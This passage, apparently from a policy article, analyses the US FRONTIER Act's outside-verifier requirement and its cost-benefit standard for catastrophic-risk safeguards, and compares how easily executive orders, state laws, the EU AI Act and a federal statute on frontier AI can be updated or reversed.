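The FRONTIER Act would come closest to a test of performance in the United States. Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards and other measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.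 In symbols, the safeguards are good enough if

B > p × H,

where B is the expected benefit, H the harm a catastrophe would do and p the chance of one with the safeguards in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model should bring $10 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The safeguards pass if they keep the chance of catastrophe below 10%. If the model were twice as useful, they would pass at anything below 20%. Taken literally, the standard allows weaker safeguards on more useful models, and those tend to be the more capable ones.

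The definition of catastrophic risk causes a second problem. It counts help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". If "publicly available" includes answers anyone can get from a rival's poorly safeguarded chatbot, one company's carelessness would lower the legal standard for the rest, as it can on the industry's scales for grading jailbreaks.

Failing the assessment also wouldn't automatically take a model off the market. The verifier would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours only if it found the risk was imminent, and the secretary would then decide what to do. Even so, an outsider with full access would have to give an opinion on whether the safeguards were adequate, which the federal orders of 2023 and 2026 didn't require.

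### What flexible policy does better

Speed is the best argument for leaving AI policy to executive officials. Trump signed his June order about two months after Anthropic began sharing Mythos with selected partners. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft two days after he signed it, and nearly six months later Trahan was still revising the safety rules. Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That also counts against any statute that fixes technical details, including his own.

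The computing threshold shows how a law can be harder to update than an executive order. Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure three years later. It would let officials raise the threshold by rule, which would exempt more models, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous future model might well fall below the threshold. Officials could have corrected this themselves under Biden's order, but under the act they would probably need Congress to change it.

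But the power to update the threshold ended with Biden's order, and events in spring 2026 suggest that a few phone calls from executives may be enough to delay a new order. Flexible policy doesn't always mean light regulation either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Lennett that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop algorithms, as Anthropic found ten days later.

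Legislators can get some of the durability of law and some of the flexibility of executive policy by writing the duty into law and leaving the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A later official could change the requirements, but would normally have to repeat the process and defend the result in court. That process is too slow for repairing a classifier after a new jailbreak, which the developer would still have to do itself. It should be fast enough for deciding what a safeguard has to withstand, and it should still prevent a new administration from dropping the requirement on its first day.

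The table sets out what it would take to reverse each instrument and how each had fared by early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who can reverse it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order on reporting | The president alone | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
| Mandate of the US testing body | The commerce secretary or the president | Two new names and a narrower focus, but it still tests models for weapons and cyber risks |
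| Mandate of the UK testing body | Government ministers | A new name and a narrower focus in 2025 |
| Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws | The president, and courts can block it | Officials formed the task force, but several other steps ran late |
| Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing | The president alone | Officials finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it |
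| State frontier laws | The state's legislature and governor, or Congress through preemption | California's applies, New York's starts in January 2027, and two attempts at preemption failed in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, if it passes | Congress with the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers without it | Still a bill, with its preemption clause under revision |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member states' governments, on a proposal from the Commission | The EU postponed the high-risk duties and kept those on general-purpose models |
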